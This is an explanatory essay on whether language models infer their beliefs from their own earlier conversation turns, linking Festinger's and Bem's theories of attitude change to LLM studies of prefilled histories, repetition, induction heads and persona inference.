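# Do language models infer what they believe from their own earlier words?

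## How a conversation reaches the model, and what counts as its belief

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is such a program set to continue a conversation. Each time it replies, its input includes its earlier replies, which can affect what it says next. Researchers still dispute how this happens. A model might answer the same way twice because one fixed disposition produced both answers, or because the first answer is in its input and it makes the second consistent with the first. Psychologists have long argued over a similar question about people. Leon Festinger held that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them, while Daryl Bem held that people often infer their attitudes by observing their own behavior.

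*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that many programmers will know. A user asks a model to fix a bug. The fix fails, the user pastes the error message back in, and the model offers the same fix again and insists that the code is correct. After several rounds, the user opens a new conversation, and the model produces a different solution that works. The model is the same, but its input no longer contains the failed attempts.

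Nam and colleagues tell this as a common experience, without a transcript. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, print a real one, which differs a little in that the user adds information at each turn. A small model, Qwen3-4B, has to work out what John earns by selling planks from an 80-foot tree. Told only the height, it assumes a cylinder ten inches across and computes a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It carries that figure through every later turn and arrives at $97.80. When Huang and colleagues hid the model's earlier replies and left the user's messages in place, it worked in feet of trunk and got the right answer, $96. (The invented diameter would have cancelled out. The damage came from an arithmetic slip in the volume, which later turns took over unchecked.)

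A repeated mistake is, on its own, only weak evidence that a model is following its earlier words. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 trivia items that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got wrong twice. Starting a new chat corrected none of these errors, so they did not depend on the conversation. To tell such errors from ones caused by the model's earlier words, we need to know exactly what a model receives when it answers.

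### What the model receives

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Nothing the user or the model writes during an ordinary chat changes them.

The model's input changes as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation every time. In the guide's examples, a request containing only the greeting "Hello, Claude" takes up 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. The next request takes up 30 because it also contains Claude's reply, "Hello!", and a new question from the user, so Claude reads its own reply as part of the input. Anthropic also offers, in a trial version, threads that keep the conversation on its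 servers so that the programmer sends only the new messages, but the model still has to read the whole transcript.

A model's context window is all the text it receives as input when it produces its next reply, including its own earlier replies. Role labels mark who said what, with "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Software joins the labelled messages into one long string, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. These markers affect the model's replies because of its training. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on conversations in which user and assistant alternate.

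The labels are still text, and a model can generate them itself. Under Tran's settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued past the marker that should have ended its turn, wrote the header of another assistant turn and repeated its answer there. Tran had to cut the output at that header before scoring it.

Given the string, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the string and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces the end-of-turn marker. So from the second token of a reply onward, the model's input includes its own words. The same mechanism that lets it continue a sentence also connects its tenth reply to its first.

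Nam and colleagues write θ for the weights, x for the question and c for whatever else the context window contains. An answer to the bare question is a draw from π_θ(· | x), and an answer late in a conversation is a draw from π_θ(· | x, c). The weights are the same in both. A fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains none of the earlier turns, gives the first distribution. The studies that bear on self-inference mostly compare it with the second.

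### Rewriting a model's past

Whoever sends the transcript can also change it, and Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude. An assistant turn is therefore any part of the conversation labeled as the model's, whoever wrote it. Text that someone else puts there is a prefill, though programmers often use the word for the opening of a reply that the model is about to finish. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the user asks for the Latin word for "ant" and gives three lettered options, the programmer starts Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply with "The answer is (", and the model adds only the letter C. The same method works for whole earlier turns.

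Experimenters have used this freedom in several ways. Nam and colleagues inserted "I think the correct answer is" and an incorrect option into one or more assistant turns, then posed the question again. On multiple-choice questions they drew the wrong option at random, so the transcript often showed the model giving an answer it would seldom have given. Huang and colleagues replaced each assistant turn with a one-sentence summary or with a placeholder recording only that a response had been provided. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) keeps the text the same but changes the attribution, presenting the model's first reasoning and answer either as its own previous turn or as a quotation from another participant.

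A researcher can run a language model with identical weights on two different conversation histories. A psychologist cannot do the same with a person, because someone who has written an essay cannot go back and not have written it. The psychologist instead compares two groups of people and hopes that they were alike to begin with.

The model has no separate record to check the conversation history it receives against. In one test, Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or computer code of the same length. In one case the model apologised, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". They take this as a hint that the model treats assistant turns as privileged. They may be right, but this is a single case found in a spot check, and a transcript in which an assistant had talked nonsense would naturally continue with a first-person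 apology anyway.

### The answer distribution

A model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all the possible answers to a question. Asking the question once gives only one of those answers. Researchers can read the distribution from the model's output if they have access to the probabilities, or estimate it by asking many times in fresh copies of the same context.

How much of the distribution shows up in the answers depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that the researcher chooses. If the model gives option i the score s_i, the software draws option i with probability

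p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where T is the temperature. A low T exaggerates the differences between the scores and a high T flattens them. At the limit of zero, which researchers call greedy decoding, the most probable option always wins. (The direction is easy to get backwards. Huang and colleagues caught a DeepSeek model doing so: it had earlier written a formula that multiplied the scores by its "temperature" instead of dividing, and it then explained that low temperatures spread the probabilities out. With its earlier replies hidden it explained the matter correctly.)

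Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate a politician from 1 (very unfavourable) to 7 (very favourable). The figures in this table are invented.

| Context and temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, T = 1 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 4.26 |
| Fresh context, T = 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 8% | 57% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4.28 |
| Fresh context, T = 2 | 4% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 24% | 12% | 6% | 4.20 |
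| After a favourable essay, T = 1 | 1% | 2% | 8% | 37% | 34% | 14% | 4% | 4.59 |

The first three rows describe the same model in the same context. In the last row, an essay praising the politician comes earlier in the conversation, and the mean is a third of a point higher. Greedy decoding would miss this change because 4 is still the most probable rating. If another two percentage points moved from 4 to 5, the greedy answer would jump by a whole point, though the mean would hardly move. Sampling is noisy. With fifty answers in each condition, the difference between 4.26 and 4.59 is only about one and a half standard errors, so a researcher could easily fail to detect it.

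Temperature affects how to interpret published results, including the one above that seemed to count against the influence of earlier words. Tran used greedy decoding throughout, so when the original question is asked in a fresh chat, the model should be nearly guaranteed to repeat its original wrong answer. The 81 failures show that these errors did not depend on earlier turns, but not how much probability the right answers had or whether the earlier turns had reduced it.

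Nam and colleagues sampled answers, but for some tasks at a very low temperature. In one, they asked three large commercial models to say Yes or No to 56 controversial claims, fifty times each, at a temperature of 0.1. Fewer than 5% of answers departed from a model's usual side. At that temperature, a model that leaned only 60 to 40 would still give its majority answer about 98 times in 100, so the apparent firmness could come largely from the setting. But the temperature cannot explain why 28% of answers flipped when an earlier assistant turn had taken the opposite side.

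Earlier turns can change how spread out a model's answers are, as well as which answer it favours. Nam and colleagues measured spread by entropy, which is 0 when a model always picks the same option and 2 when it picks evenly among four. On hard science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's entropy was 0.58 with no history, 0.09 after two assistant turns containing the same planted answer, and 0.02 after five. Llama-3.1-8B's entropy fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.16 to 0.68 after five turns. Nam and colleagues describe the models as becoming more confident. Their answers did become more consistent, but the models had received no evidence about the questions apart from the planted answers.

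### What "belief" can mean here

The measures that might show what a model believes do not agree with each other. Tran tracked four of them through the same conversations: the confidence the model states when asked, the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer, the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether that answer is true, and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell right first answers from wrong ones. When Tran simply asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer 200 trivia questions again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of the answer's words rose by 0.14 and the probe's output by 0.15, while the probability of "true" did not change. The pattern was different in other models, but their measures also diverged. Tran concludes that the four measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying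 confidence.

A model's internal activity can also change during a conversation, even though its weights stay constant. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that directions in this activity that researchers use as readouts shifted over a conversation about chakras. They moved partway back after one added exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The paper acknowledges that playing the critic may simply have made the model less confident in what followed.

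Here, a model's "belief" means its tendency to give certain answers in a given context, as shown by the distribution of its answers. This definition does not assume that the model experiences anything. It also allows a model to have one belief in a fresh context and another twenty turns into a conversation, without deciding in advance which is the real one.

### Stored or constructed

When a model reports an attitude, does it retrieve something stored in its weights or construct an answer on the spot from its context window? Social psychologists have debated a similar question about people for decades.

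In *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, Russell Fazio (2007) defends the view that attitudes are stored in memory. He treats an attitude as a piece of knowledge that associates a thing with an evaluation of it, much as "bread" is associated with "butter". These associations vary in strength. A strong one comes to mind whether or not the person wants it to. Most people, for example, find cockroaches disgusting without deliberating. At the weak end, a person has no stored evaluation, as when someone who has never cared about college basketball hears the name of a coach. Fazio's main argument is that creatures have to learn from experience, and that a theory without stored evaluations gives researchers no good way to ask how past learning affects present judgment.

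Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues that people evaluate things in order to act, and since action depends on the situation, a judgment that shifts with context may be working as it should. He suspects that enduring attitudes appeal to psychologists partly because observers in general like to explain behaviour by what a person is like. He thinks the core findings can be explained without assuming any lasting disposition. If survey answers change with the order of the questions, for example, a believer in stored attitudes can attribute the change to imperfect measurement, while Schwarz would see people forming their judgments as they answer.

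Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, faced this choice in practice when they built simulated people out of a language model. The model receives a text containing a character's memories and present observations, and continues it with what the character does. This resembles Schwarz's picture, but every answer a model gives depends as much on its weights as on the text it receives. The weights hold whatever the model learned in training, including evaluations of cockroaches and politicians. Useful experiments therefore measure how much an answer changes when the context changes and the weights do not, and whether a disposition persists across fresh contexts and rewordings of the question. A disposition that persists can reasonably be called a stored preference.

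In people, both accounts can apply to the same attitude. Fazio accepts that a person may first infer an attitude from their own freely chosen behaviour, as Bem proposed, and then store it in memory. A language model cannot store an attitude in this way during a conversation. Whatever it infers from its earlier words stays in the context window and is absent from the next new chat, unless somebody copies it into that chat or later trains the model on the transcript.

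## Bem's theory: inferring an attitude from one's own behaviour

Bem developed his theory largely by reinterpreting other people's experiments, above all one that Festinger ran at Stanford with James Carlsmith. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes how 71 male students each spent an hour on tasks meant to be boring. Each man spent thirty minutes loading twelve spools onto a tray, emptying it and loading it again, then another thirty turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes so that the students would think this was the whole study.

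The experimenter then claimed to be comparing students who, like the subject, began the tasks with no expectations with students who had first heard from a hired helper how enjoyable the tasks were. He said that the helper had just cancelled and the next student was already waiting. He asked the subject to fill in, then and perhaps again in future, and offered some men one dollar and others twenty. The men who agreed went next door and told a young woman, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks were fun. When she said that a friend had found them boring, most of the men kept saying they were fun. A control group did the tasks but was not asked to praise them.

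Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know which group each man was in, asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The interview appeared to be part of a separate survey by the psychology department. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among the men who got twenty dollars, and +1.35 among those who got one dollar. Answers about taking part in a similar study followed the same pattern but varied more. The groups hardly differed in how much they said they had learned, which was unrelated to the lie.

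Each group had only twenty men. Based on the published test statistic, the true gap between the one-dollar and twenty-dollar groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7 points. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded data from eleven men, seven of them from the one-dollar group, including two who had told the woman that the tasks were boring. Dropping men who would not go along with the lie may have left a group more inclined to believe it.

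### Discomfort or inference

Festinger's explanation starts from two pieces of knowledge that do not fit together. The man knows that the tasks bored him, and he knows that he told somebody they were fun. A good reason for saying so makes the conflict smaller. Festinger and Carlsmith let D stand for everything that clashes with the statement and C for everything that supports having made it, and they treat the total dissonance as a function of

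D / (D + C)

Suppose D is 4, an invented number. If one dollar is a reason with a weight of 1 and twenty dollars is a reason with a weight of 6, the fraction is 4/5 for the man paid one dollar and 4/10 for the man paid twenty. The man paid one dollar is therefore less comfortable. He cannot take back what he said, but he can reduce his discomfort by deciding that the pegs were quite interesting.

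Festinger and Carlsmith also considered another explanation for the one-dollar men's ratings, that these men had tried harder in the conversations and convinced themselves. Janis and King had found in the 1950s that people who improvise a speech move towards its position more than people who only hear one or read one aloud, perhaps because they think up new arguments and convince themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith therefore taped the conversations and had two raters, who did not know the payments, score them for content and persuasiveness. The twenty-dollar men scored slightly higher on every measure.

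Bem argued in 1967, and at greater length in 1972, that the result can be explained without any discomfort. If you overheard a stranger tell someone that a task was fun, and you knew he had been paid twenty dollars to say it, you would learn little about what he thinks. If he had been paid only a dollar, you would probably suppose that he more or less meant it. Bem's proposal, self-perception theory, is that the man infers his own attitude in the same way, from what he did and the circumstances.

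The theory comes in stronger and weaker versions. Sivacek (1978), in *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, describes Bem as holding that people have no direct knowledge of their inner states, including hunger and pain, and so must infer them. A 1970 paper by Bem and McConnell makes a weaker claim, quoted by Greenwald (1975), that people infer their attitudes from behaviour only to the extent that internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". On this version, someone with a toothache can know he is in pain without observing his own behaviour. Participants' feelings about the pegs and spools may well have been weak enough to meet Bem's condition, since even the control group's average rating was close to neutral.

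If subjects reason like observers, then observers with the same information should reach the same answers. Bem tested this in 1967 by playing students a tape that described a man doing Festinger and Carlsmith's tasks. Some students then estimated how much he had enjoyed them. Others first learned that he had accepted either one dollar or twenty to praise the tasks to the next subject, and heard a recording of him doing so. The students' estimates were highest when he had taken one dollar, which was also the condition in which Festinger and Carlsmith's subjects had given their highest ratings.

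The match shows that the public facts are enough to produce the pattern, but not that the original subjects inferred their attitudes from those facts. A person who changed his mind to relieve discomfort could arrive at the same attitude. Critics also objected in 1968 that Bem's observers did not know what a subject had thought beforehand, while the subject presumably did. Bem and McConnell replied with an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own views and then tried to recall their earlier attitudes. The students' recollections had shifted towards their new attitudes, so they may not have had the old ones to use as evidence either.

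Agreement between actors and observers can also depend on what each focuses on. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the actor agreed with actors who focused on themselves, and both explained the act by the actor's own motives. Observers who focused on the situation agreed with actors who focused outwards, and both explained the act by external inducements.

### The inference as a formula

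Bem put his theory in words, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same inference:

posterior odds of the attitude = prior odds × P(act given the attitude and the situation) / P(act without the attitude, in the same situation)

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 is 4 to 1. The prior odds reflect all the person's evidence other than the act, including any internal cues. The fraction measures how much better the attitude explains the act than the situation alone does.

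Suppose somebody has written an essay in favour of a policy and wonders whether she supports it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Prior probability that she supports it | How she came to write | Probability of writing if she supports it | Probability of writing if she does not | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Freely | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | On command | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
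| 0.02 | Freely | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | On command | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

If she has no idea what she thinks of the policy, an essay she chose to write changes her estimate of her own attitude a lot, and one she was ordered to write hardly changes it. If she is nearly sure that she opposes the policy, even a freely written essay leaves her estimate of the probability that she supports it at 8%. The formula therefore already includes Bem's condition that internal cues be weak.

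The probabilities on the right are the beliefs of the person making the inference, and they may be wrong. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment they probably were. Of the 27 men offered one dollar, 26 agreed to be hired, and so did 22 of the 24 offered twenty. Most of these men are unlikely to have enjoyed turning pegs, so agreeing to praise the tasks for one dollar was nearly as poor a sign of enjoyment as agreeing for twenty. A man who knew how readily the others agreed should have learned almost nothing about his own attitude from agreeing himself. Bem's explanation works only if the subjects, and Bem's observers, underestimated the pressure to help an embarrassed experimenter who asks for a favour. This is plausible, because people tend to explain actions by character and overlook the situation, which psychologists call the correspondence bias. The theory therefore depends on how people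 actually interpret behaviour, which can differ from what the evidence warrants.

### Trying to separate the theories

Both theories predict that people who freely argue against their own view will move towards what they said, so psychologists looked for cases where the predictions differ. Some proposed reminding people of their original attitude before measuring the new one. In Festinger's theory the reminder should make the conflict stronger and produce more change, while in Bem's it should strengthen the internal cues and produce less. Greenwald sets out both predictions but argues that they do not unequivocally contradict each other. If a reminder reduced the change, for example, a defender of Festinger could say that people find it harder to give up a view they have just recalled, and that they relieved their discomfort in some other way.

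A better test was to vary how people explained their discomfort, because discomfort plays no role in Bem's theory. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a pill with no active ingredient, telling some that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that they would feel nothing. The students then wrote an essay against their own position, either by choice or under instruction. Those who wrote by choice generally shifted towards the position they had argued. The shift disappeared among students who could blame the pill for any tension they felt, and grew among those who expected the pill to relax them. If people merely infer their attitudes from their behaviour, what they were told about the pill should not have affected the shift in this way.

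In 1977 Fazio, who later defended stored attitudes, proposed with Zanna and Cooper that each theory has its own domain. Students in their experiment wrote in favour of either a position more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, or a position they rejected. Some could blame any unease on the booth they sat in. Those students did not change their attitudes after arguing for a rejected position, but they still did after arguing for an acceptable one. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper concluded that Festinger's theory covers behaviour that really contradicts a person's attitude, while Bem's covers behaviour that the person finds acceptable. This fits the formula fairly well, since people give a reasonable prior probability to a view they find acceptable.

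### The multilab replication

In this type of experiment, called induced compliance, a researcher leads a person to argue for a position and then asks for that person's own attitude. After the 1950s, most researchers varied choice instead of payment. They ordered one group to write the argument and reminded the other that it could refuse. Under both theories, the second group's attitudes should change more.

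In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They fixed the design and the main analyses before collecting data. They based the study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found a gap of 2.4 standard deviations, enormous for social psychology.

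At least a week before the main session, students rated how much they agreed that their university should raise tuition fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9. Two laboratories used another unpopular policy instead. In the main session, students had up to five minutes to write arguments for the policy, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter told one group to begin. With another group, the experimenter reminded students that taking part was "completely up to you", waited for each to agree, and handed over a form to sign. A third group was also given a choice, but its students suggested other topics for the committee to look into instead of arguing for the policy.

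| What the students wrote | How free they felt to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Rise since the earlier survey | How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in favour, by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Arguments in favour, as instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Other topics, by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

Choice made no detectable difference to attitudes (−0.03 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.04), so even a small effect of the expected kind is unlikely in this setting. Writing the arguments did increase support for the policy. Students who had argued for it by choice supported it more than students who had written about something else, by 0.26 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.34), or about half a point on the nine-point scale. The raw rise of a full point overstates this effect, because support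 also rose by half a point among students who never argued for the policy.

Supporters of the older findings questioned whether the instructed students had lacked a choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that these students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible for what they wrote. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team accept that this rating was higher than in most earlier work. But they found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory.

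Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, regrouped the students in the replication data by how free they said they had felt. Among those who argued for the unpopular policy, only the ones who reported a lot of freedom moved towards it. Because the students were not randomly assigned to feel free, this is weaker evidence than the original analysis, although it looks like the missing choice effect. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with firm views might both feel less free while writing against them and be less likely to change them. They also point out that the relation was reversed in the group that wrote on other topics, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

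The older experiments are weak evidence in any case, because they were small. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 experiments in which people wrote essays and the researchers varied how much choice they had, and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. They calculated that a simple comparison of two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the earlier studies had that many. The 104 include Zanna and Cooper's study, with ten people per condition, and Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's, with eight. The attractive idea that Festinger's and Bem's theories each explain different cases therefore rests on very little data.

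The lack of a choice effect in the replication is weaker evidence against Bem's theory than it might seem. Students' average support started at about 1.6 out of 9, and when people are that sure of their view, the formula allows only a small shift, as the step from 0.02 to 0.08 illustrates. A large study of a question on which students had no firm opinion would be a fairer test.

Bem's theory has more trouble explaining why students who were told what to write changed their attitudes as much as the others. If his theory is right, they should have inferred almost nothing about their own attitudes from those essays. Janis and King's older explanation fits this result more easily. Both groups spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and they may have found some of those reasons convincing. Vaidis and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

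They do count one finding against Bem, which is that students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted and more uncomfortable than those who wrote on other topics. Self-perception theory does not predict this, though it does not forbid it either, since people can dislike a task and still draw conclusions from having done it. Festinger needs the discomfort to cause the change, and the data give no sign of that. Among students who argued for the policy by choice, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to it. (The most determined opponents of higher fees would presumably both hate the task and keep their opinion, so this does not refute Festinger.)

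### What the theory predicts for any system

The formula applies to anything that has a record of its own acts, some prior information about its attitudes, and a way of combining the two. It doesn't require feelings, so it could describe a language model reading its earlier replies. Researchers can therefore adapt induced compliance experiments to language models, as they have done by asking GPT-4o to write essays about Vladimir Putin.

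An essay with good arguments may shift any reader's attitude, and the shift that occurs regardless of who wrote it is called a content effect. Bem's theory predicts an additional shift, the authorship effect, when the same essay is presented as the model's own, because only an essay that the model takes to be its own is evidence about the model's attitude. The human experiments above could not cleanly isolate the authorship effect, because the same people always thought of the arguments and wrote them down.

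The theory also predicts a choice effect, a further shift when the model has reason to think it could have written something else. The size of the effect depends on how likely the model thinks chatbots are to write what they are asked to. Chatbots write most of the essays people request, for and against almost anything, so a model that had learned this could infer little from writing one more, even if it was told it could choose freely. A Stanford student who knew that 26 out of 27 men had said yes would be in the same position. A choice effect would suggest that the model interprets its behaviour much as people interpret theirs, including their correspondence bias. If there were no effect, the model might not make this inference at all, or it might make it with accurate probabilities.

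Both effects should be smaller where prior knowledge is strong. If a model gives the same answer to a question in every fresh context, writing an essay for the other side should barely change that answer. If its answers already vary, the essay should shift them more. Equal shifts in the two cases would be hard to explain as inference, though most theories of persuasion would also predict a smaller shift when answers are consistent.

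Bem's test can also be applied to language models. In Bem's theory, an observer who knows what the subject knows about the act and its circumstances should attribute to the subject the same attitude that the subject reports. An experimenter can use a second copy of the model as the observer and show it the transcript as somebody else's. If the two copies agree, the first may have relied only on the transcript and on how any copy would interpret it. If they disagree, and the first copy's account of itself better predicts its answers in fresh contexts, then the first copy has some information about itself that the transcript does not contain.

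## Two ways earlier text shapes later answers: repetition and inference about the speaker

Repetition is a simple alternative to self-inference. Text makes similar text more likely, so a model that has called a politician "strong" may do so again merely because the word is already in its context window. The model may instead use the transcript to estimate what kind of speaker's words it is writing, and answer as that speaker would. This is closer to Bem's theory, but the model could do the same for a character in a play.

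### How a model copies

A language model connects each token to earlier ones through components called attention heads. At every position, each head computes a weight for each earlier token and draws information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Even a small model has dozens of heads, arranged in successive layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can copy a pattern together. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The head in the earlier layer has added to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the head in the later layer, called an induction head, finds the token marked this way and makes "sat" more likely to come next. The same steps then make "on", "the"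 and "mat" more likely. An induction head doesn't need to understand the words it copies, and Olsson and colleagues identify such heads by showing a model the same sequence of random tokens twice.

They also suggested that in large models these heads match loosely, so that a passage merely similar to an earlier one gets a similar continuation. Their evidence for large models was only correlational. Later work supports part of the idea. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights could predict artificial sequences only at chance level when researchers switched off their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else was contributing. One candidate is a type of head that builds a compact representation of the task set by earlier examples.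 *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that these heads are distinct from induction heads, though correlated with them.

### Why repetition feeds on itself

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much more likely a language model finds the words of a sentence when that sentence has already appeared once. For example, "oranges" might become more likely after "I love" if the text already contains "I love oranges." The test used a thousand sentences from Wikipedia, a thousand from books and a thousand strings of random tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised it further, up to a ceiling. The model, which had 750 million weights, is very unlikely to have learned this by imitation, because back-to-back repeated sentences make up about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text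 used to train it.

Xu and colleagues supplied the sentences themselves, so the repetition effect does not depend on the model having written them. But the tendency to repeat grew faster for sentences to which the model initially assigned a high probability, and a model's own sentences tend to be of this kind. A model may therefore repeat its own words more readily than someone else's, even if it does not recognize them as its own. An experimenter who compared a model's own essay with a human's could mistake this for an effect of authorship. A safer comparison would use the same text and change only the author label.

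Newer studies find the same self-reinforcement, with complications. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave models with up to 6.9 billion weights the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. They then presented each repeated passage twice, without the opening that had led to it. The models produced the same loops, but with much lower probabilities at first and partly through different attention heads, so identical repetition can have different causes even inside one model.

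In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), researchers found internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that drive endless repetition. Amplifying these features made a model repeat itself more, and suppressing them reduced the repetition. Ordinary, useful repetition depended on the same features, which the researchers had not expected, so training a model to suppress them could damage useful repetition too. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer also get stuck repeating themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces this to their heavy attention to the most recent tokens. Once those tokens are all repetitions, the model attends to them even more.

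Few conversations end in a literal loop, but models can also copy their earlier replies in subtler ways. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that act step by step in mazes, on websites and in other simulated settings. They found that each token in a new reply attends disproportionately to tokens around the same position in earlier replies, even when the wording varies. The fortieth token, for example, attends disproportionately to tokens around the fortieth position. As the history grows, attention to earlier assistant turns rises, while attention to the user's turns stays about level.

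This seems to hurt performance. Averaged over eight settings, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds, while Llama3.1-8B scored 48.3 and 58.6. GPT-4o-mini lost much less (64.6 against 66.0) and did better with the full history in two settings. A full history also contains more stale observations, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether copying is to blame. Wan and colleagues tried to reduce the copying by training models to prefer the actions they chose with a short history. With the full history in view, Qwen's score then rose to 59.0, but Llama's slipped to 47.9. The evidence that copying causes the losses is therefore decent for Qwen but weak for Llama.

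### Inferring the speaker

Training a model to continue documents also encourages consistency in another way, because good prediction requires using the earlier text as evidence about its author. If the first half of a letter is by a fervent royalist, the second half probably is too, including the parts on subjects that the first half never mentions.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots as playing characters. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will say that the champions are France, the 2018 winners, as a well-informed person would have said before Argentina's win. They compare the model to an improvising actor because nobody has fixed its part in advance. In their account, the model maintains a distribution over the characters who might have said everything in the transcript so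 far, and each exchange narrows it.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about raw models, which haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to finished assistants. They propose that a model learns many characters from its training documents and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a chat begins with a strong expectation about who is speaking, and a few odd replies may not overturn it.

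### An equation for the update

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how fast such expectations change. They gave models transcripts in which a user asks whether various statements are "something you would say", and the assistant answers Yes or No as a psychopath, a narcissist or some other character would. Then they asked about a new statement and recorded how much probability the model gave to the answer that fits the character. Their equation is

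log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here x is the transcript and c is the hypothesis that the speaker has the character in question. The term o(c|x) is the odds of c given the transcript. N is the number of earlier answers, all of which fit the character. The constant b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ sets how much the answers count as evidence, and α sets how quickly additional answers lose force. The term a·m belongs to a separate intervention, in which the researchers push the model's internal activity towards the character with strength m. In an ordinary chat m is zero. The probability of a fitting answer is then

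p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log o))

This is the formula used above for Bem's theory, written in logarithms, with a discount for accumulating evidence. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are −4 + √N.

| Earlier answers in character (N) | Log odds | Probability that the next answer fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
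| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The probability reaches one half when N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which here is 4², or 16. If later answers counted as much as the first (α = 0), N would be 4. A push with a·m = 1 would lower N from 16 to 9.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour with five characters, leaving out some strengths of the push. At those strengths, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same kind of curve but took on the characters after only a few answers.

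The fit is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model infers a speaker. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four constants to averages over a hundred transcripts, and the curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A copying mechanism that gained strength with each example could produce much the same shape. The equation describes how examples accumulate in general, and it also fit well (a correlation of 0.96) on a task with no character, in which models learned a scrambled set of labels for financial news.

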